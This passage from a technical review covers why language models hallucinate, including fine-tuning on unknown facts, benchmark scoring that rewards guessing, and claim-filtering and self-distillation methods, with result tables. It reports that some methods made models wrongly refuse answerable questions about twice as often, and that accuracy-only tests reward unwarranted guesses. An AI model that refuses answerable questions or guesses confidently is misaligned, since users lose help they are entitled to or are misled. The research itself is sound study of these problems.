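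Always choosing the most probable output doesn't reliably fix this. "I don't know" has a probability of 5%, far more than the 0.26% of any single date. But a model writes one token at a time. If dates begin with the month, each 31-day month has a probability of about 8%, so the model starts with a month and then has to add a day.

Once the date is on the page, the model may also treat it as evidence, the mistake that made Swamy and colleagues' learner latch onto a wrong lever. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the prize box. An imitator that doesn't know opens one at random. If it then reads its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain of a prize:

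$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action $a$ as the imitator's own choice, which is not evidence about the boxes. In ordinary text, a precise birthday usually comes from someone who knew it, so a model that has just invented one is likely to continue with more confident detail rather than a correction.

The mistake disappears when the imitator can already see what the expert knew, because its own action then adds no information. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often reveal nearly all of what the expert knew. Their analysis concerns an ideal predictor, so it explains how an imitator can become convinced of its own guess but does not show how often this happens in real models.

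### Experiments with known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They divided known facts into three groups, by whether the most probable answer was always, sometimes or never right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions from each group and tested it on other questions without giving it any documents to consult.

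| Training facts | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on always-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Training worked best on facts that the model knew imperfectly. Unknown facts lowered accuracy mostly late in training, because the model learned them much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, removing them made almost no difference if training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes. By 50 passes the model had memorised all the training facts, and accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. Across all the runs, learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known fact raised it.

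Accuracy also fell on other kinds of questions. For example, training on the locations of unknown places lowered accuracy on questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned a general tendency to give answers that aren't based on its existing knowledge.

However, the main experiment could not observe that habit directly. Every training example gave an answer, whether or not the model already knew it, so none of the models learned to say "I don't know", and an increase in guessing could not show up as a decrease in such replies. The researchers instead measured the loss of facts the model had known before.

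Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit itself. They proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar, namely the distribution of answers with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples:

$$P_{\text{blind}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal L(P,s_i),$$

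where $s_i$ is the target or reward for example $i$.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as their answer. Both models did well on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second's toward an even split between B and C.

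In one experiment, a model was trained on trivia questions, with the answers to unfamiliar ones replaced by "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not linked to unfamiliar questions, and its replies did not vary with familiarity. So models can detect that a question is unfamiliar, and the training targets determine how they respond.

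Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when abstaining scored 0.

### A habit of guessing, or forgetting?

Later experiments confirmed that learning new facts does harm, but their explanations differed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught a model some of these biographies, so they could be sure which facts it had learned. Then they fine-tuned it on questions. If all the questions about one kind of fact concerned people whose biographies it hadn't been taught, accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than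 half, even for people whose biographies it had learned.

The mix of known and unknown facts mattered more than the number of unknown ones. As long as some questions of each kind were about known people, accuracy declined slowly until questions about unknown people dominated. When a kind of question had no known examples, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. The affected models also put less weight on the person's name when producing the answer. That makes sense if the name didn't help with any training question of that kind, since a guess based on the rest of the question would do about as well. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the weight on names and much of the accuracy.

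The main evidence against a learned habit comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). They first reproduced the 2024 result on a different model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy did not fall.

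They then taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If answering questions about unknown places taught a general habit, both should do equal harm. With a million facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names made partly of code:

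| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model (cosine) | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite similar old ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Penalizing drift from the model's earlier predictions cut the fall in the original experiment from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

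This is strong evidence that the fall in accuracy comes from interference, and interference probably explains much of what Gekhman and colleagues measured in 2024. It does not refute Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, whereas the original argument concerns questions whose answers the model never knew. A model that had learned to invent answers only for unfamiliar names would show no hallucinations on their test.

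Some false answers involve no missing knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a model producing an association common in its pretraining text instead of the one the prompt supports.

### Errors that begin before fine-tuning

Kalai and colleagues give an explanation that does not depend on fine-tuning targets. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. A language model can serve as the judge if it accepts any statement whose probability is above a threshold. If the pretraining text contains no errors, then

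$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false answers, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For a birthday the model has never seen, the judge can do no better than chance. With two valid replies (the date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, the bound is about 99% minus $\delta$. Ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

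The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Such a model would, however, be badly calibrated and have a high pretraining loss. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) also found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of well-known books, or about systematic facts, such as arithmetic. Invented references to well-known works therefore need another explanation.

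Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ a mistake loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argue that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guesses in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

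### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that a calibrated imitator will invent birthdays. They differ on what fine-tuning adds, which suggests three comparisons.

The simplest check is to look at a model before fine-tuning. PaLM 2-S placed Benedict in Louisiana before it was fine-tuned on the dataset, so unknown facts in the fine-tuning targets did not cause that answer. However, its prompts included four questions with answers, which may have encouraged it to answer.

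Researchers can also change how they score answers without changing the facts. Kang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, and their model went from guessing to abstaining. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, though it doesn't show how much public benchmarks influence the training of commercial models.

The remaining comparison changes only the facts in the fine-tuning targets. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen 3 4B on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed in how many of the factual claims in those answers the model could already recall. They then asked the models for biographies of 500 people.

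| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Share of claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. The claims in its training answers were known to the model, so refusals were a sign of missing knowledge. In the other two versions, many answers also contained claims unknown to the model, which made refusals a less clear sign. The mismatch argument predicts this result, and pretraining cannot explain it because all three versions started from the same pretrained model. The test covered one model and one dataset, and the training answers with no known claims were also shorter.

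Pretraining therefore explains why a model lacks some facts and why it guesses when it lacks them. The fine-tuning targets influence whether it keeps guessing. How much each contributes to the errors of a commercial assistant is still unclear.

### Rewriting the targets to fit what the model knows

The most direct remedy is to change the training answers the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown half of their training answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

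Long answers need to be filtered claim by claim, because one paragraph can mix known and unknown claims. In Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues use a stronger model to split each training answer into claims and write five questions about each one. The model they plan to train answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the other claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. This process kept about 79% of the factual claims.

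They compared this with other ways of adjusting the targets, again using 500 biographies.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the model itself (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Written by the model, then checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original, without low-confidence claims (UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
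| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Training on the model's own answers did not help because they included guesses, and training on a guess reinforces it. Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. UNIT arguably made a better tradeoff, since it removed almost a third of the unsupported claims while keeping almost all the supported ones. *PRISM* (2026) cites two other approaches, dropping whole examples that are unfamiliar to the model and using softer targets that give the reference answer less than full probability.

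Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse questions that have answers. The rates below follow from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report on three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable.

| Unanswerable questions contain | Unanswerable refused, original | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, original | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
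| A false premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| An invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| An invented noun in a real question | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Wrongful refusals roughly doubled in every set. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of these were requests for creative writing, which required little factual knowledge. Its average score on general tests of coding, mathematics and similar skills fell by only 0.9 points.

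A model can learn to refuse without losing so many true claims. OLMo 3's developers released versions of their 7-billion-parameter model from successive stages of training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies and made 4,638 supported claims, 31% of all its claims. After further training on preferences and by reinforcement learning, it refused 229 but made 4,860 supported claims, or 52%. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same pretrained model, produced 120 refusals and 3,730 supported claims, or 47%. Recall Rewrite used much less training data, about 3,500 examples, so the comparison does not show which approach is better.

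## What happens when a model imitates itself with the answer in view?

Recall Rewrite changes the training answers to fit what the model knows. In on-policy self-distillation, the model instead writes its own attempt at each problem, and a copy of the model with the reference answer in its prompt gives feedback. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review, reports that two groups proposed the idea independently within days of each other and that more than two hundred works have followed.

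### How the model teaches itself

Training on one mathematics problem takes four steps.

1. The student receives the problem and writes an attempt, which the original version cuts off at 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem, a worked solution and an instruction to reason for itself. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt, it gives its probabilities for the next token.
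3. The loss is the forward KL from teacher to student, averaged over the attempt, with a cap on how much any one vocabulary item can add.
4. Training changes the student's weights. The teacher keeps the weights the model had at the start.

Suppose the student is about to write a sign in an equation and gives "+" a probability of 60% and "−" 40%. The solution in the teacher's prompt has a minus there, so the teacher gives "+" 5% and "−" 95%. Ignoring the cap, the slope of the loss with respect to each sign's score is again the student's probability minus the teacher's. This is 0.55 for "+" and −0.55 for "−", so training lowers the score for "+" and raises the score for "−".

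Reinforcement learning would give the whole attempt a single reward at the end, which wouldn't show which of its hundreds of tokens caused the failure. Ordinary on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token but requires running a larger model alongside the student. Self-distillation also gives feedback on every token, without the larger model.

Robert and Qader report early results in which the original method matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematics. It used one short attempt per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 36.7% to a peak of 43.9% on AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems, and finished training at 41.1%. The method reduces computation by less than it reduces generated text, because one training step can take nearly twice as long.

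### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

The student cannot see the solution that its teacher sees, so it can at best copy an average of the teacher's predictions. Its loss cannot fall below the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution.

For example, suppose a problem has two good first steps and reference solutions use them equally often. If the teacher gives 90% to the step in its own reference, the student's best policy is 50% for each, and a loss of 0.37 remains at that decision.

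In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that this leftover harms training. The slope on the first step's score is −0.4 when the reference uses that step, which pushes the score up, and +0.4 when the reference uses the second step, which pushes it down. These pushes cancel on average, but training processes one small batch at a time, and each problem comes with a particular solution. Early on, the student is far from the average teacher and most of each update is useful. As the student gets closer, the useful part shrinks while the solution-specific pushes stay the same size. The student can then lower its loss further by learning which solution goes with which question, and Yang and colleagues call the result leakage.

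They trained a model that handles images and text for 100 steps. Its validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The KL divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and levelled off near its starting value, whereas under ordinary on-policy distillation it fell steadily. The model also referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one answer it expressed doubt about its calculation because the result did not match the imaginary reference.

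The curves are consistent with the argument, but the student's mentions of a reference solution are weak evidence that it memorised links between questions and answers. Every teacher prompt contains a reference solution, so even the average teacher is likely to mention one. A student that copied the average perfectly could learn to do the same without memorising anything.

The floor on the loss is also less firm here than in the car example. Each training problem usually has only one reference solution, so a large enough student could remove the remaining loss by memorising which solution goes with each problem. It could also remove some of the loss by learning to solve the problems, which is what the developers want. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) acknowledge in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that a sufficiently capable student could infer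 something about the reference from the question. So the argument explains how leakage can arise without proving that it is inevitable.

Yang and colleagues' fix is to let the reward decide whether a token becomes more or less likely, and to use the teacher only to adjust by how much. Let $A$ be positive if the attempt did better than the model's other attempts at the same problem, and negative if it did worse. The credit for token $y_t$ is

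$$\hat A_t=A\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big],\qquad w_t=\left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)},$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and clip keeps $w_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 60%, the token gets 10% more credit in a successful attempt and about 8% less blame in a failed one. The teacher can never turn credit into blame.

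On five benchmarks that combine images and text, the average scores were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus a self-distillation loss | 52.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.9 |
| Reward sets direction, teacher sets size | 56.2 |

Adding the two losses together did worse than reinforcement learning alone, which supports not letting the teacher influence the direction of the update. The size of the final gain is surprising, though, because the teacher can change a token's credit by at most 10%, and $\lambda$ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps.

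### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

An informed teacher can also be useless without doing harm. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove this in *PAST* with a task in which the model writes $T$ bits and succeeds if they are all the same. The student picks each bit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten bits.

The teacher is given the student's complete attempt and recommends its last bit at every position. An attempt that followed these recommendations would succeed every time.

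However, the last bit is independent of everything the student has written before it, so whatever the string so far, the teacher's target is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The average target gives each value a probability of 1/2, which is what the student already does. Distillation therefore leaves the student unchanged, and the loss stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.693, per bit.

Choosing the first bit at random and repeating it would have been a perfect policy for the student. It needs no hidden information, but the teacher's advice never favours it. The same would happen if the hidden information were a reference solution, chosen at random from the two correct strings, and the teacher always recommended its next bit.

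Feng and colleagues show that when advice raises the student's chance of success on average over the hidden information, that improvement survives the averaging. They therefore train the teacher as well as the student. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and the reference solution. It learns to match the student's probabilities when the attempt is correct, and when the attempt is wrong, it learns by reinforcement to find a successful continuation, with a penalty for departing from what the student would write.

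They tested the two changes separately on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with three runs of each. The model scored 38.6% on three mathematics contests before training.

| | Teacher doesn't see the attempt | Teacher sees the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher not trained | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Teacher trained | 42.9% | 48.4% |

Neither change had much effect alone, but together they added 5.6 points to standard self-distillation (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 8.3). In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was under one point.

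### What the solution adds to the teacher

Hossain and colleagues measured how much an informed teacher can do that its student cannot. They cut off the student's attempts at between 10% and 90% of their length and had the model continue them with different information in its prompt. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

| Added to the prompt | Failed attempts, 1.7 billion | Failed attempts, 4 billion | Correct attempts, 1.7 billion |
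|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Reference solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |

Seeing the reference solution helped the teacher mainly when the student had gone wrong, and much of that help came from seeing the answer. When Hossain and colleagues removed the answer from the solution and excluded problems where it still appeared elsewhere in the text, the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 points to 13 for the smaller model and from 17 points to 1 for the larger.

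Most of the training feedback still goes to failed attempts. Only 28% of the smaller model's training attempts reached a correct answer, and 62% hit the token limit before giving an answer.

In theory, copying such a teacher makes the student less certain, because an average of several confident distributions is more spread out than each of them. In the example with two first steps, the teacher's entropy is 0.33 and the student's is 0.69. During training, the smaller model's entropy reached 0.70 under the standard method, compared with 0.49 under the version Hossain and colleagues propose. The share of positions where student and teacher ranked the same token first fell from 93% to 89% under the standard method and stayed at 93% under theirs.

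The cap on the loss is another possible cause. It removes the upward push on tokens that the teacher favours much more than the student does, and it affected roughly 30% of positions. The total loss is also a poor measure of hidden information. With the smaller model, more than half of the difference between teacher and student came from the prompt format, because only the teacher was in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The content of the reference accounted for 30% of the difference with the smaller model and 17% with the larger one.

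Their method, OASIS, trains on attempts where the teacher has little advantage. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and training uses the shortest one that reaches the correct answer. The teacher's prompt contains another of the student's attempts, usually an unsuccessful one, instead of the solution, so the method needs only final answers. The table gives average scores on three contests.

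| Parameters | Untrained | Standard | Standard, four times as many problems | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 40.2% | – | 40.7% |
| 4 billion | 59.9% | 61.8% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the standard method stops helping as models grow, because its gain shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.1. But with more training problems, the method gained 2.2 points at 8 billion parameters, so much of the apparent limit comes from how long it trained. OASIS still did slightly better in that comparison. About a quarter as many problems contributed to its training, but it had to generate four times as many attempts. Most of the scores come from single runs.

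### Losses in reasoning models

Robert and Qader warn of losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length. The figure comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026). It is the relative loss in the worst-affected of five models, equal to 6.4 percentage points.

| Model | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | 17% |
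| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | 5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | 1% |

The scores are averages over 16 attempts at each problem in three contests, with up to 38,912 tokens per attempt. When Kaur and colleagues set the limit between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as they had before training, or better. They did worse only with longer limits, where untrained models benefit most from extra reasoning and the trained models stopped sooner.

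Training attempts were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the models' scores may have fallen because they stopped writing long answers. A control experiment suggests that this is not the whole cause. Under the same limit, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that did not have the solution. When the teacher had the solution, the student's score fell to 35.0%.

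Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher has no reason to hesitate when it can see the solution. They counted "forks", positions where the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 25%, so the reasoning could continue in several ways. When the teacher saw the full solution, the typical share of forks in a reasoning model's attempts fell from 8.3% to 3.5%. In a model that answers without long reasoning, it stayed near 6%. The informed teacher also gave lower probabilities than the student to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a correction. The trained students used these words less, even though they still needed to check their work because they couldn't see the solution.

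### Is it the information, or what the student writes?

Kaur and colleagues' control suggests that the hidden solution causes the harm, but the harm also depended on the student's own text. Qwen3-4B kept its score, at 59.0%, when they turned thinking mode off for training and on for the test, but fell to 53.2% when thinking was on for both. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), by an overlapping team, had reported the same contrast, with losses of 8 to 11 points when thinking was on.

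In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) prepared 5,319 problems with six kinds of hidden information, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with the teacher in thinking mode and the student answering directly, then tested the student in thinking mode. The table shows some of the gains after 100 steps.

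| Hidden information | Average length | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 tokens | 1.8 points |
| Answer to another problem | 13 tokens | 1.7 points |
| Correct answer | 13 tokens | 2.4 points |
| Polished solution | 526 tokens | 3.1 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 tokens | 2.4 points |

More than half of the best gain was possible without hidden information. The student could still learn from the teacher because the teacher used the same weights in a different mode. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this extra benefit was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of hidden information. So an improvement after self-distillation is not by itself evidence that the solution helped.

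Zhang and colleagues then had the student write its training attempts in thinking mode too. By step 50, the gains had turned into losses with all three kinds of hidden information, and a second model family showed the same reversal with the full trace. They conclude that the value of a reference depends on which attempts the teacher uses it to judge.

This fits Kaur and colleagues' results better than it may seem to. If teacher and student start with the same weights, mode and prompt, their probabilities are identical and there is no loss to reduce. When both are in thinking mode, all of the initial signal therefore comes from the hidden solution. When only the teacher is in thinking mode, part of the signal comes from the difference in mode, which the student can learn. The harm may require both a hidden solution and long reasoning in the training attempts. However, Zhang and colleagues'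 change also made the attempts longer and reduced the share of each one that the loss covered, so it does not isolate the effect of the mode.

Feng and colleagues got a conflicting result when they also trained Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. Standard self-distillation raised its score by 4.2 points, whereas Kaur and colleagues saw it fall by 6.4 points. The two teams used different losses, but neither study shows whether that explains the difference.

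The role of words like "wait" is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that informed teachers discouraged these words whether or not the student was in thinking mode, although training did harm only in thinking mode. Removing or reducing the loss at those words changed how often the student used them by about 1% at most and did not improve accuracy. But the researchers tested this on a student that answered directly, which training was already helping, so the result does not show what would happen in thinking mode.

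### Which hidden information is safe?

Robert and Qader attribute the harm to the kind of hidden information used, not to self-distillation itself. They take their criterion from robotics, where hidden information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it has when it acts. They rank the final answer as riskiest and the worked solution next, and consider plans, lists of criteria and error messages safer. They warn that the evidence only partly supports this order.

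The criterion is harder to apply to mathematics than to a robot's camera. A solution can in principle always be reconstructed from the problem, so the criterion depends on whether this particular student can do so. The evidence on the final answer is also mixed. Kaur and colleagues found that the final answer did less damage than the full solution, the opposite of the ranking.

The evidence for the ranking comes from *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared several kinds of hint on two general tests. The teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student had 1.7 billion.

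| Hint | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps, worked out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Steps, not worked out | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summary | 65.8 | 43.6 |

An outline of the steps helped a great deal, but an outline with the steps worked out did not. This is good evidence that more information is not always better, but it comes from one training method with a larger teacher, so the outline may not be the better of the two when a model teaches itself.

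That training method tries to separate two reasons why an informed teacher does better: it may be more capable, or it may just have the hint. Yu and colleagues give the hint $p$ to both models during scoring and measure the gap that remains for each token $y$ of the student's attempt at problem $x$:

$$\mathcal A=\left|\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x,p)}{\pi_S(y\mid x,p)}\right|.$$

If the teacher gives a token 90% and the student, with the same hint, gives it 85%, the gap in log probability is 0.06, and the student mainly lacked the hint. If the student gives it only 30%, the gap is 1.10, which suggests a difference in ability. The method imitates the teacher most strongly where the gap is large and the teacher is more confident than the student. Elsewhere it pulls the student less strongly, either toward the teacher or toward the student's own probabilities with the hint.

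The student's average over eight benchmarks rose from 39.1 to 51.4, close to the teacher's 52.8. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 43.9, and three self-distillation methods scored between 41.8 and 42.8.

To test the measure, Yu and colleagues dropped the 20% of tokens with the largest gaps from ordinary distillation, which roughly halved its gain. Dropping random tokens, or those with the smallest gaps, made little difference. The large-gap tokens clearly matter, but they may matter only because the teacher and student disagree most there, which makes the loss largest. A large gap also does not mean that the student has the capacity to close it.

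### Where hidden information has helped

Feedback on a specific mistake has worked well. One of the two original methods, self-distillation policy optimization, runs the student's program and shows the teacher the error message. Robert and Qader report that it solved 48.8% of problems on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning. In another comparison they describe, the teacher saw either a reference solution or a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The critique did better by 5.3 points. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the attempt, even where the student was right, whereas the critique changed them mainly at the errors. DemoPSD instead follows the teacher less closely wherever the teacher and student disagree strongly.

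*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that act over many turns. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, so the extra information in the prompt is only the stronger agent's actions. One model learns to act with and without this information at the same time. This method outperformed the usual approach of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that approach had access to the stronger agent's full reasoning.

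Self-distillation can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it solves. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher's prompt contained one of the model's own successful solutions, chosen at random and usually a common one. Training made common solutions more common, and some rare but correct ones disappeared.

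## Can the target be moved to where the learner can reach it?

When a learner cannot copy its target, developers can change the target. Several methods described earlier do this. Local updating picks the best translation on the system's own list, retargeting fits a human motion to a robot's joints, a teacher assistant is a model placed between a large model and a small one, and some robot teachers train with extra noise so their actions are easier to predict.

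The common idea can be written as an optimisation. Let $\pi_T$ be the teacher's policy, $\pi_S$ the learner's current policy and $q$ a possible target. The developer looks for

$$q^*=\arg\min_q D(q,\pi_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D'(q,\pi_S)\le\delta,$$

where $D$ and $D'$ measure distance and $\delta$ limits how far the target may lie from the learner. If $\delta$ is zero, the target is the learner's own behaviour, and training teaches it nothing. If $\delta$ is very large, the target is the teacher, and the method is ordinary imitation.

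A second version keeps the limit but picks the target that performs best at the task, whether or not it resembles the teacher. By most measures of distance, the first version still picks a target for Christiano's slow robot that fails at the task, while the second picks one that stacks the blocks slowly. However, the second version requires someone to judge success.

The limit is also only a rough guide to what the learner could learn to match. A learner may be able to learn a policy far from its current one, and may be unable to match a nearby target that depends on information it lacks.

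### Teachers that adapt

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a three-player game in which the human demonstrator adapts to the machine. Hugh, a human, always performs the task, but tries to look like the machine while doing it. Arthur, the machine, has no information about the task and only tries to look like Hugh. Eva, a second machine, sees each result and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced it. The game continues until one of the players is stuck.

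Suppose Hugh can stack blocks in 3 seconds and Arthur needs 10. Eva can tell them apart by speed, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds, which Arthur can match. The distance measures that disagreed about this robot now agree, because an exact match is best under all of them.

The argument assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. Hugh always succeeds, so she can identify Arthur whenever he fails. If she can no longer tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur must be succeeding. The game breaks down when Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one that Hugh cannot learn and one that Arthur cannot learn. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but Arthur will never learn to cross it by copying Hugh. Arthur learns only what both can do in the same way, which may be much less than either can do alone. Christiano relies on a further process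 he calls bootstrapping to go beyond this limit, and he is unsure how often it would work.

The game keeps some of the safety that makes imitation attractive. Neither machine is trained for its effects on the world, and a catastrophic action would give Arthur away if Eva recognised it. However, Hugh has to understand what makes him look human to Eva, and this may be difficult if her judgements are opaque. Arbital does not describe any experiments.

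In 2012, He, Daumé and Eisner, in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, automated the teacher's side of this bargain. Their method follows DAgger, but a coach replaces the expert. In round $i$, the coach labels situation $s$ with the action

$$\arg\max_a\,\big[\lambda_i\,\mathrm{score}_i(s,a)-L(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{score}_i$ measures how strongly the learner currently favours an action and $L$ is the action's loss on the task. This applies the hope derivation from machine translation to actions. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 once the learner has a policy, and it shrinks by a factor of $e$ each round, so the coach becomes stricter.

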